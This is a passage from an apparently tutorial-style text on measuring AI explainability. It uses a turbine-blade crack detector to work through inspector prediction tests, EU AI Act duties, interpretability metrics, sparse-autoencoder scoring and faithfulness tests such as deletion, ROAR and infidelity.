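| 0 to 3 | 57 to 60 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.0029 | 0.0039 |
| 5 | 55 | 0.0082 | 0.0121 |
| 6 | 54 | 0.0187 | 0.0308 |
| 7 | 53 | 0.0361 | 0.0670 |

With 54 passes, the probability is 3.1%, which is below 5%, so the lower bound is above 80%, at 81.2%. With 53 passes, the probability is 6.7% and the lower bound is 79.2%, so the system fails. The contract can therefore require at least 54 of 60 randomly drawn inspectors to pass.

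Requiring 54 passes protects the company more than the supplier. A system with a true share of 90%, comfortably above the requirement, has only a 61% chance of reaching 54 passes. At 95%, the chance is 97%. A supplier who understands the arithmetic will aim for 95% or ask for a larger sample.

### What 54 passes leave open

The biggest gap is that inspectors may be able to pass the test without the explanations. Suppose the model is right about 18 of the 20 photographs. An inspector who ignores the guide and correctly judges whether each blade is cracked will predict 18 verdicts and pass. The company could guard against this by testing a second group without the explanations, or by including more photographs that the model gets wrong, such as cracks on dull blades.

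Prediction is also only one sign of understanding. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, argue for treating understanding as a set of human abilities. An inspector may predict a flag but be unable to say what would remove it, or to recognise when the model is operating outside the conditions it was designed for. An inspector may also predict most of the model's verdicts from a wrong idea of how it works, such as the rule about dark lines. Bohlender and Köhl similarly warn about judging understanding by its effects, since an engineer who is given the finished fix for a bug can repair the program without understanding what was wrong.

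The calculation accounts only for chance in the selection of the 60 inspectors. If they all see the same 20 photographs, and those happen to be easy, the bound of 81.2% holds only for easy photographs. The calculation also assumes a single attempt. A supplier whose true share is exactly 80% has a 3.1% chance of passing once, but about a 6% chance of passing at least once in two attempts with fresh inspectors, so the contract should limit retests. The result also no longer applies once the supplier retrains the model.

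The company has to set the 80% threshold by judgment, since no calculation produces it. It has to judge how much harm a confused inspector can do, and whether it matters who the other 20% are. If they all work the night shift, the inspectors at one site could be unable to anticipate the system every night.

### What the EU AI Act adds

For some systems, the law sets duties that no contract can waive. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains three articles that bear on explanation, all for systems that it classes as high-risk:

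- Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for its deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it.
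- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer must explain clearly what role the AI system had in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were.

The blade system itself may fall outside these articles, because the Act largely leaves civil aviation to aviation law. A clearer case would be an AI system that management in the same workshop used to rate inspectors by how often they override flags. If management dismissed an inspector partly because of that rating, the system would probably count as high-risk under the Act's list of uses in employment, and the inspector could demand an explanation under Article 86. The inspector would need the reasons for that one decision, which a score from 60 colleagues would not provide. In Köhl and colleagues' terms, Article 86 has a different target group and explanandum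 from Articles 13 and 14, so it needs a separate requirement.

None of this fully binds high-risk systems yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). It postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety legislation. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical force before December 2027.

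Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether these duties call for a measurable degree of explainability. Sovrano and colleagues argued that they do, based on the Commission's 2021 proposal, which did not yet contain Article 86. Article 13 of the proposal includes the phrase "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", which the final Act kept. They interpreted this transparency as meant both to enable users to work with the system correctly and to let providers and authorities verify that it complies. They expected technical standards to introduce metrics, because a provider that follows the relevant standards is presumed to comply.

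Their paper sets four minimum demands on any such metric, and the inspectors' test meets some better than others. The metric should apply to every kind of AI model, which a prediction test does. It should be intelligible, accessible and reproducible, and Sovrano and colleagues worry about subjective evaluations. The test involves human subjects, but it counts their right answers rather than collecting their opinions, so another team could repeat it. The metric should also adapt to the goals of different audiences, which would take a new set of tasks for each audience. Finally, it should focus on risk, which the test does badly because a wrong prediction about a harmless scratch counts the same as one about a crack that could break a blade.

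Leue and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis against this reading, in which Walke, Bennek and Winkler concluded that the Act's provisions are too abstract to yield specific metrics. The Act's treatment of accuracy supports that conclusion. Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them, but Article 13 has no equivalent requirement for transparency. Legislators could have used the same wording there if they had wanted a transparency score, so the argument for a legally required number is weak. But providers still have to show somehow that deployers can interpret the output, and a result such as 54 out of 60 would be better evidence than a statement that the system has heat maps.

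### Conflicts with other qualities

An explainability requirement can make other requirements harder to meet. The conflict with accuracy depends on the choice of model and is a separate topic. Conflicts with other requirements arise even when the model stays the same.

Explanations weaken security because they reveal information about the model to anyone who can see them. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues showed that an outsider can rebuild a model with far fewer queries from gradient-based explanations than from predictions alone. These explanations indicate how strongly each input affects the output. A competitor with access to the workshop's heat maps might copy the crack model in this way. Bohlender and Köhl let a security policy restrict what an explanation may reveal.

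The documented privacy risk concerns training data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested whether an outsider could work out that a particular record had been used to train a model. Some gradient-based explanations leaked a significant amount of this information. Such a leak might reveal which airlines had sent damaged engines to the workshop, if the records were blade photographs, or could reveal that a person had been a patient at a particular hospital, if they were medical records. Both studies show that leaks are possible, but they used models that are small by today's standards, so the amounts they measured may not carry over to current systems.

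Explanation methods that cover parts of the picture and rerun the model leaked less in the privacy experiments, but they are slower. If a method covers 400 patches of a photograph one at a time and each run takes 10 milliseconds, the heat map takes 4 seconds, which is all the time the inspector has for the blade. The workshop could pay for faster hardware. Testing also costs money, because 60 inspectors at an hour each is 60 hours of work, repeated every time the model is retrained.

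Explanations can help or harm usability. Chazette and Schneider surveyed 107 software users in Brazil and Germany in late 2018 about the advantages and disadvantages of explanations. Many expected explanations to help them understand or operate a system. But of the 177 disadvantages the researchers coded, 48 were about unnecessary information, 28 about getting in the way of using the system, 16 about lost time and 6 about the load on the computer. Chazette and Schneider conclude that whether explanations conflict with usability depends on the design. They also found that standard usability advice, such as showing only what the user needs and avoiding technical language, addresses most of the complaints.

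The respondents were comfortable with technology and were mostly thinking of everyday applications such as navigation, so they may be a poor guide to what inspectors want. Obaidi and colleagues also note that, in general, people asked directly whether they want explanations tend to say yes because the drawbacks do not occur to them. Even so, 71 of the 107 respondents wanted explanations only on request. The workshop could follow that preference by requiring the heat map to stay hidden until the inspector presses a key. The acceptance test would have to work the same way, since inspectors who never press the key will learn nothing from the heat maps.

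## Can interpretability be measured on the model itself?

A measure computed from the model alone would be much cheaper than the acceptance test with 60 inspectors, and any two engineers who applied it would get the same number. The usual measures count the rules in a rule list, the levels of a decision tree, or the nonzero coefficients in a linear model.

Such counts are of little use for the crack model, which has millions of parameters. Suppose the workshop also tries a simpler design. Ordinary software finds the darkest line in each photograph and takes eight measurements, such as the line's length, contrast, distance from the edge of the blade and the brightness of the surrounding metal. A small model then uses these eight numbers to determine whether to flag the blade.

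The small model could be a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. In a tree of depth three, an inspector answers at most three questions to reach a verdict, though the whole tree may contain seven questions and eight endpoints, or leaves. The small model could also be a linear model, which multiplies each measurement by a coefficient, adds up the products and flags the blade if the total is above a threshold. If three of the eight coefficients are zero, the inspector can ignore those three measurements.

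Engineers can also make size part of the training objective. Rudin, who would reserve the word "interpretable" for models that need no separate explanation, chooses the model f that minimises

(share of training examples that f gets wrong) + λ × size(f),

where size is the number of rules, leaves or non-zero coefficients. The number λ is the extra error that the engineer will accept to make the model one part smaller. Say a tree with 4 leaves gets 6% of the training photographs wrong and a tree with 9 leaves gets 3% wrong. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.10 and 0.12, so the engineer picks the small tree. With λ at 0.005, they are 0.080 and 0.075, and the large tree is better. To set λ sensibly, the engineer needs to know how much harder 9 leaves are to follow than 4.

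### Counting the steps in one prediction

Part counts also can't be compared across types of model, because nobody knows how many leaves of a decision tree equal one coefficient of a linear model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. They used sparsity and tree size as stand-ins for interpretability within each type of model, but concluded that no objective scale covers all types. They therefore compared the methods mainly on how well they predict.

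Operations are one candidate for a common unit. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations a computer performs to get from one input to one output. In a tree, each question takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and making the comparison. In their examples, a path with five questions takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32. Both fit the formula 3d + 2 for a path with d questions, because the leaf at the end adds one look-up and one check. A path through the depth-three tree therefore takes 11 operations.

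The linear model needs 8 multiplications, 8 additions (7 to sum the products and 1 to add a constant), and 1 comparison with the threshold. A count comparable to the tree's would also include a look-up for each of the eight measurements.

| Operation | Depth-three tree | Eight-term linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ups | 4 | 8 |
| Checks for the end of the path | 4 | 0 |
| Multiplications | 0 | 8 |
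| Additions | 0 | 8 |
| Comparisons | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 25 |

The linear model takes a little over twice as much work by this count. But an inspector working by hand would not count look-ups and path checks as work, and without them the totals are 3 and 17, a ratio of almost six. The count also gives multiplying 0.37 by 2.8 the same weight as seeing that 3 is more than 2. A requirement that limits the number of operations would have to state how to count them.

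Image networks commonly perform billions of multiplications for each picture. At one per second, four billion would take about 127 years.

### Whether the counts predict what people can do

Slack and colleagues gave 1,000 online participants three models each: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model whose total is converted to a number between 0 and 1) and a very small neural network. The inputs were made-up numbers labelled with letters, so outside knowledge didn't help. Participants first worked out the model's answer, using a worksheet for the logistic regression and the neural network. Then one input changed slightly, and they had to give the new answer without a fresh worksheet. Guessing would get half the answers right on each task. The results cover the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried.

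| Model | Correct answer | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54% for the network is statistically no better than guessing. The ranking matches what most engineers would expect, but the operation count explains only part of it. People took longer as the number of operations rose, sometimes more than 30 minutes for a network. Their accuracy clearly fell as the count rose among the trees, but showed no clear trend among the regressions or the networks. The networks also all needed more operations than the regressions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of operation count from that of model type. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations, but the only models of that size they tested were networks.

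Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the complexity of one type of model. They wrote sets of rules by hand about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, and asked people to apply the rules, to check a recommendation against them, or to say whether a changed input would alter the result. In two of the experiments, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. In others, the researchers varied how often a condition recurred and how many newly defined concepts the rules contained. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and excluded all but 52 to 70 in each, mostly for failing the practice questions.

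Each extra line added about 1 second to the response time, and each new concept added about 6 seconds. Repeating a condition had no significant effect. A count of rules would therefore miss new concepts, which slowed participants most. If the workshop's rules defined a "suspicious line" once and then used the term in four places, the rule set would be shorter, but the inspectors might be slower. Participants in the experiments answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in place than when they gave it a name.

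None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and think participants therefore responded to any difficulty by taking longer. An inspector with four seconds per photograph cannot take longer, and might make mistakes instead.

### A model that people can predict and still fail to correct

The contract's acceptance test rewards models that inspectors can predict. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such models also help people make better decisions. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices, mostly with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its coefficients as well. Every version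 of the model made the same predictions for all but one apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the two-feature model and its coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions, which is consistent with the structural measures. But they followed their model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden, even though on ordinary apartments both groups would have done better on average by accepting their model's predictions.

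The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than participants who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, but not in a third, where 1,000 people had to estimate every price themselves before they saw the model.

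Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had overloaded people, who then overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned half the participants that the apartment was unusual. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but the difference disappeared when there was one. This is consistent with overload but doesn't prove it. All four experiments also tested members of the public on a single task, and an inspector with ten years' experience of examining blades may be harder to distract.

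The researchers had used the model's coefficients to design the three-bathroom trap. Seeing the coefficients therefore helped them find the model's weak points, although it hindered people who were estimating prices. If the workshop switches to the eight-term model, its engineers should probably see the coefficients, while its inspectors might do better with a warning about glare.

### Whether a simpler model has to be less accurate

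Rudin gives evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, so the workshop cannot assume that a small model would miss more cracks than its large one. One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but a machine-learned list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of earlier offences, has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 competition on credit scoring, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes.

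COMPAS is a weak benchmark, however, because experts designed it without a standard learning algorithm. Matching it does not show that three rules can match the best black box. Rudin relies on other studies of reoffending to support that claim.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. When data is limited, many different models often fit it about equally well, which Rudin suspects is why unrelated algorithms so often get similar scores on the same data. All the models whose accuracy is close to the best form the "Rashomon set". The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Rudin concedes that accurate simple models can be hard to find. Choosing the best rule list is computationally hard in general, although an algorithm did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

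Most replies to Rudin concern how widely the argument applies. *Transparent AI* (2025) accepts it where relationships are simple or well understood, but expects a larger accuracy gap for data with very many inputs or subtle patterns. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque combinations of models were more accurate than interpretable models, but by a limited margin. It also describes a study of real policy decisions that found no direct trade-off. That study challenges Rudin on a different point, because its interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

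Billa and colleagues cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off, though it covers mainly one family of models. Billa and colleagues' own benchmark compares only interpretable methods, so it cannot measure the gap between those methods and black boxes. They found that methods that search for very compact models take significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". They also found no stable ranking of methods for yes-or-no problems such as flagging a blade, so the workshop would have to try several.

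If the workshop's simpler design for photographs is less accurate, the measuring step is probably the main reason. If the software measures a scratch and ignores the crack beside it, no tree can recover the information about the crack. Rudin's alternative for images is a network that bases its verdict on how closely parts of a picture resemble parts of training pictures. Early versions were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. An inspector could see that the network had matched the edge of blade 47 to a crack in a training photograph, but the network also learns what counts as a resemblance, and the inspector could not examine that in the same way.

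One of Rudin's proposed regulations would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The workshop could do this easily. If the crack model misses 5 of 100 cracked blades in a test set and the tree misses 9, the company can decide whether missing 4 more per 100 is acceptable in exchange for using the tree.

*XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that is meant to be both accurate and interpretable. A second network breaks its inner workings down into separate features that people can name. XNNTab was more accurate than standard interpretable models on nearly all the data sets tested, which suggests that simple models are sometimes less accurate. Whether it counts as interpretable depends on how good those features are, and counting rules or coefficients cannot establish that.

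### Finding features inside a large network

Size is of little use for measuring the interpretability of large networks, because nobody can follow ten million parameters any better than a hundred million. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look inside a network for parts that each have a recognizable meaning. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

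One popular remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations of one layer, the numbers the layer produces for a given input, as a longer list in which most entries are zero. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

The W's and b's are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The long list h contains the features, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. Training minimises

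‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the error in rebuilding x, and the second is the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. As in Rudin's formula, λ sets how heavily complexity is penalized. In a typical setting, a layer with 1,000 activations would get 64,000 features, of which 32 are active for any one input.

Researchers have mostly used the method on language models. For the crack model, it might produce one feature that is active for thin dark lines and another for bright patches near an edge, which would lead an engineer to the glare problem.

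Developers usually judge an autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilds the activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could score perfectly on this measure without helping anyone understand the network, because it could reserve one feature for every possible input and activate only that feature each time.

### Scoring the features automatically

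Nobody can read 64,000 features by hand, so a language model does it in two steps. It first receives examples that activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "bright reflection beside the edge of a blade". It then acts as a judge: it gets new examples, some of which activate the feature, and predicts from the description which ones do. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes the score as

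score = (1/M) × Σ 1[ŷ_m = y_m],

where M is the number of new examples, y_m is 1 if the feature is active on example m and 0 if not, and ŷ_m is the judge's prediction. The bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If the judge is right about 88 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.88. When half the photographs activate the feature, tossing a coin would score about 0.5.

Like behavioural accuracy, this is an agreement rate, but it is measured for one feature at a time. The test resembles the one with 60 inspectors, with a language model in their place. A high score means that the description is a good guide to when the feature is active. The feature might still have no effect on the crack score, and an inspector might not understand the description.

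### High scores on networks that nobody has trained

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether the scores depend on the network having learned anything. They took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the learned parameters with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on the original and randomised networks and had a language model describe and judge 100 features from each. Other researchers had already used similar checks on heat maps.

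For the largest model, the scores of the trained and scrambled networks overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each word received fresh random numbers every time it appeared, and there the judge did little better than chance. The scores therefore depend on some structure, but that structure can come from the text. Some words are rare in the text whether or not the network has been trained, and a feature that is active only for one such word is easy to describe.

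Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, and the results support this explanation. In the trained network, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In the scrambled networks, features stayed tied to one or a few words.

The result is less clear-cut for the smallest models, where the trained network scored visibly higher than the scrambled ones. Earlier researchers had also found a clear difference in single-layer networks and in networks trained on chess games. All of these models are tiny by the standards of 2026. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful, but recommend always reporting a randomised network's score next to them. A score of 0.88 is less impressive if a scrambled copy gets 0.85. Even the gap of 0.03 does not fully measure what training achieved, because features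 can become more abstract without becoming easier to describe.

### What the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 add

SAEBench tests autoencoders on eight measures, and Karvonen and colleagues used it to test more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. One of several practical measures uses a classifier that has to recognise people's professions from text but has also picked up on gender. The researchers switch off the few features most closely linked to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. The equivalent for the workshop would be to switch off the glare features and check whether the crack model still finds cracks.

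Improvements on the usual measures did not reliably carry over to such tasks. The Matryoshka design was slightly worse than others on the standard trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features, but it was clearly better at keeping separate concepts apart, and its lead grew with size. Karvonen and colleagues also note that automatic interpretability scores often do not distinguish between designs, and that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several tasks.

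*CE-Bench* (2025) scores features by how they respond to contrasting texts, and its ranking of designs closely matches SAEBench's. The developers tuned part of their formula to agree with existing results, so the match is weaker confirmation than it would otherwise be.

By 2026, researchers were questioning the features as well as the scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists features that are never active, features that duplicate each other, and features that change when someone retrains the autoencoder from a different random start. The last problem affects any measurement based on the features. If two engineers train autoencoders on the same crack model and get different features, their scores describe different things, and the measure lacks the kind of reliability psychologists ask for. Barez and colleagues call for a standard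 way to evaluate claims about a network's inner workings.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, say that researchers often validate interpretation methods on only a handful of examples, and ask for tests on at least dozens of different tasks. They also want experts to review the results without knowing which are genuine. Their example of good practice is a heart disease study in which an algorithm proposed interactions between genes. Biologists reviewed the proposals blind, mixed with random interactions and interactions the algorithm had ranked in the middle. The algorithm does well under their framework, as expected, because they developed the framework's principles from it.

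The workshop could run the same blind review on its crack model. An engineer would receive descriptions and sample photographs of 20 features from the trained model and 20 from a scrambled copy, in random order, and mark the ones that would help find a fault in the system. If the engineer marked as many from the scrambled copy as from the trained model, a high automatic score would not justify calling the model interpretable.

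## How is an explanation tested for faithfulness to the model?

The heat map for blade 47 is plausible, meaning convincing to a person, but not faithful, because it highlights the crack although the score came from the glare. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, traces this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who complained that language-model researchers often conflate the two.

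An engineer found the fault by painting out the crack and the glare in turn and comparing the scores. Most tests of feature attributions do this systematically. The tester changes the input and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. These tests don't need inspectors, but the results can depend on several choices the tester makes.

### Deleting the most important inputs first

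A deletion test ranks the inputs by their attributions and replaces them one at a time, most important first, with a neutral value called the baseline. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, write the score as

Deletion = Σ f(x with its top i inputs replaced), summed from i = 1 to d,

where x is the input, f is the model's output and d is the number of inputs. A lower score is better. An insertion test works in the opposite direction, starting with a blank picture and restoring the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better.

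The three-input model f = 3a + b + 0c is small enough to check by hand. When a, b and c all equal 1, its output is 4. A faithful explanation ranks a first, b second and c last. The table compares this ranking with its reverse.

| Baseline | Order of deletion | Output at the start and after each deletion | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every input | a, b, c | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0 for every input | c, b, a | 4, 4, 3, 0 | 7 |
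| 1 for a, 0 for b and c | a, b, c | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 10 |
| 1 for a, 0 for b and c | c, b, a | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 10 |

With a baseline of zero, the test clearly separates the good ranking from the bad one. When the baseline for a is 1, the test replaces a with the value it already has, so it never removes the most important input and gives both rankings the same score. Similarly, if the engineer had filled the glare in the photograph of blade 47 with the colour of brightly polished metal, the score might hardly have changed, and the engineer would have concluded that the glare did not matter.

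### What to put in place of a deleted input

Picard and colleagues tested how much the baseline matters. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a standard image network, using over 2,000 photographs, and calculated deletion scores with different baselines, including a single colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one baseline to another, so someone who wanted to promote one method could look for a baseline that favoured it.

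Picard and colleagues also found this problem in linear models, so it does not come from the complexity of image networks. Suppose b in the small model is 5 instead of 1, so the output is 8. A saliency map shows how much the output changes per unit of each input, which gives 3 for a and 1 for b. The gradient-times-input method multiplies these numbers by the inputs, which gives 3 for a and 5 for b. Both results are correct, but the saliency map identifies the input the output is most sensitive to, while gradient times input identifies the input that contributes most to the total.

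If deleting an input means setting it to zero, deleting b first is better, because the outputs are 3, 0 and 0, for a score of 3, while deleting a first gives 5, 0 and 0, for a score of 5. If deleting means lowering an input by 0.5, deleting a first is better, because 6.5, 6 and 6 add up to less than 7.5, 6 and 6. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether gradient times input or saliency scores better, although the model and the explanations have not changed.

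Picard and colleagues prove the result for the zero baseline in general. In their second case, they add random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted input and conclude that saliency is optimal. That proof seems to contain a sign error. Positive noise raises the output wherever the coefficient is positive, so starting with the largest coefficient gives the highest score instead of the lowest. The conclusion would be right for noise that lowers the inputs. In either case, the best order depends only on the coefficients, so the general point about baselines still holds.

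A second difficulty is that a photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is out-of-distribution, meaning it resembles nothing in the training data. The network's output may fall because the picture is strange, whether or not the grey covers anything important. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered picture was from the training data, using the network's internal representations. Insertion ranked the methods more consistently than deletion did, but about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution pictures, so the consistent rankings are weak evidence that insertion measures faithfulness.

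None of the usual baselines both removed the information and kept the image realistic, and those that removed more tended to produce less realistic images. Filling the gap with a generative model does not solve this. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test deletes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene, so the classifier's output stays high. They propose computing a blank image for each network, chosen so that the network's final layer receives only zeros. This balanced removal and realism better than the other baselines, although an image that is blank for one network may not be blank for another.

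Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose that anyone who publishes a test of explanations should state its assumptions and known failures on a standard card. (XAI means explainable AI.) On their sample card, for the deletion test, they warn that correlated inputs can distort the results. If a crack always has a shadow beside it, the model may keep its score by using the shadow after the test deletes the crack. They also warn that a method could score well by picking pixels whose removal makes the picture look unnatural. The workshop should therefore state the baseline with every deletion score.

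### Deleting the inputs and retraining the model

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with strange pictures by training new models on them. Their test, which they call ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top t% of pixels in each picture with the average colour.
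3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training pictures, and repeat this five times to average out chance.
4. Measure the new models' accuracy on the altered test pictures.

The result is the drop in accuracy,

drop(t) = accuracy on the original pictures − accuracy after removing the top t% and retraining,

and a larger drop means a better ranking. As a control, Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels at random.

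The control showed that deletion without retraining can be very misleading. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the network was right 76.68% of the time. Removing 90% of the pixels at random cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but retraining it on pictures with 90% of the pixels missing raised accuracy to 63.53%. Most of the initial drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures, since the remaining pixels contained enough information to train a fairly accurate model.

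Under this test, three widely used methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random removal on any of three sets of photographs. They also did no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random removal, though Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why.

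The main objection is that the retrained model is not the one that needs explaining. Suppose the workshop tests a correct heat map, which highlights the glare in every photograph. The test removes the glare, but the new model learns to look for cracks instead, so accuracy hardly drops and the heat map looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant information and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as t rises, which would come once the test had removed all the redundant pixels. This may help if the removed pixels eventually include the crack. But the test still mainly measures how much information the pixels contain about the correct answer, whereas the workshop wants to know which pixels its own model used.

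*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another problem, a persistent bias in the results linked to how blurry the attributions are. The test also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered sets of pictures and trained five networks on each altered version of the training data. Because the test requires the training data, a buyer with access only to a supplier's finished model cannot run it.

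### Predicting the size of the change

Deletion tests use only the order of the attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also test their size. If an attribution φ gives the glare a weight of 0.5, then removing the glare should lower the score by about 0.5. For a change I to the input, their measure is

infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

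The product φ·I is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual change. A lower score is better, and zero means every prediction is exact. The tester chooses which input changes to average over, such as removing random squares from a picture.

In the small model, a, b and c are again set to 1. Each change removes one input, and every input is equally likely to be removed. The table shows how three attributions score on both tests.

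| Attribution for a, b, c | Deletion score | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30, 10, 0 | 1 | 270 |
| 1.9, 2.1, 0 | 3 | 0.81 |

The second attribution has the right order but is ten times too large. The third has a and b in the wrong order but is never off by more than 1.1. The second scores better on deletion, and the third scores better on infidelity. For a heat map that only shows an inspector where to look, the order is probably enough. An engineer who wants to know whether the glare alone pushed blade 47 over the threshold needs the sizes.

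Yeh and colleagues pair infidelity with a measure of how unstable an explanation is:

maximum sensitivity = the largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within a distance r of x.

Maximum sensitivity is high if a barely visible change in the lighting moves the heat map from one end of the blade to the other. A low value does not show that an explanation is faithful, because a heat map that always highlighted the centre of the photograph would have a maximum sensitivity of zero but give the inspector no information. Yeh and colleagues make the same point about constant explanations, and also note that an explanation may have to be sensitive if the model is.

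Averaging an attribution over noisy copies of the image, known as smoothing, often improved both maximum sensitivity and infidelity. For plain gradients on handwritten digits, in one of the two forms that Yeh and colleagues tested, smoothing halved maximum sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.28 and cut infidelity from 2.38 to 1.89. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stability and fidelity are therefore not strictly opposed, and the tension is between describing the model at one exact input and describing its average behavior around that input.

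However, Hooker and colleagues had tested the same kind of smoothing by retraining, and found it no better than a single estimate and sometimes worse. Smoothing therefore improves a heat map's measured faithfulness on one test but not on the other.

The lowest infidelity, 0.46 on the digits, came from a method that Yeh and colleagues had designed to minimise infidelity for the same kind of change that the test used. They expected this result, and it is little evidence that the method is better by any other standard. More independent evidence comes from a small experiment in which they trained one model to recognise birds and frogs from the picture and another to do so from a caption beside it, then asked 16 people to work out from the explanations which half of the image each model used. People were right 88% of the time with the lowest-infidelity explanation and 47% to 53% of the time with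 the others, where guessing would give 50%. Even in this experiment, infidelity was measured by removing exactly one half of the image, so the measure closely matched the question people had to answer.

### Scrambling the model

A more basic check is whether the explanation depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's learned parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and continuing down to the first layer. At each stage they generated the heat map again and compared it with the original:

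similarity = rank correlation between φ(x; trained model) and φ(x; scrambled model).

A scrambled model has lost what it learned, so its heat map should look different. High similarity means that the method fails.

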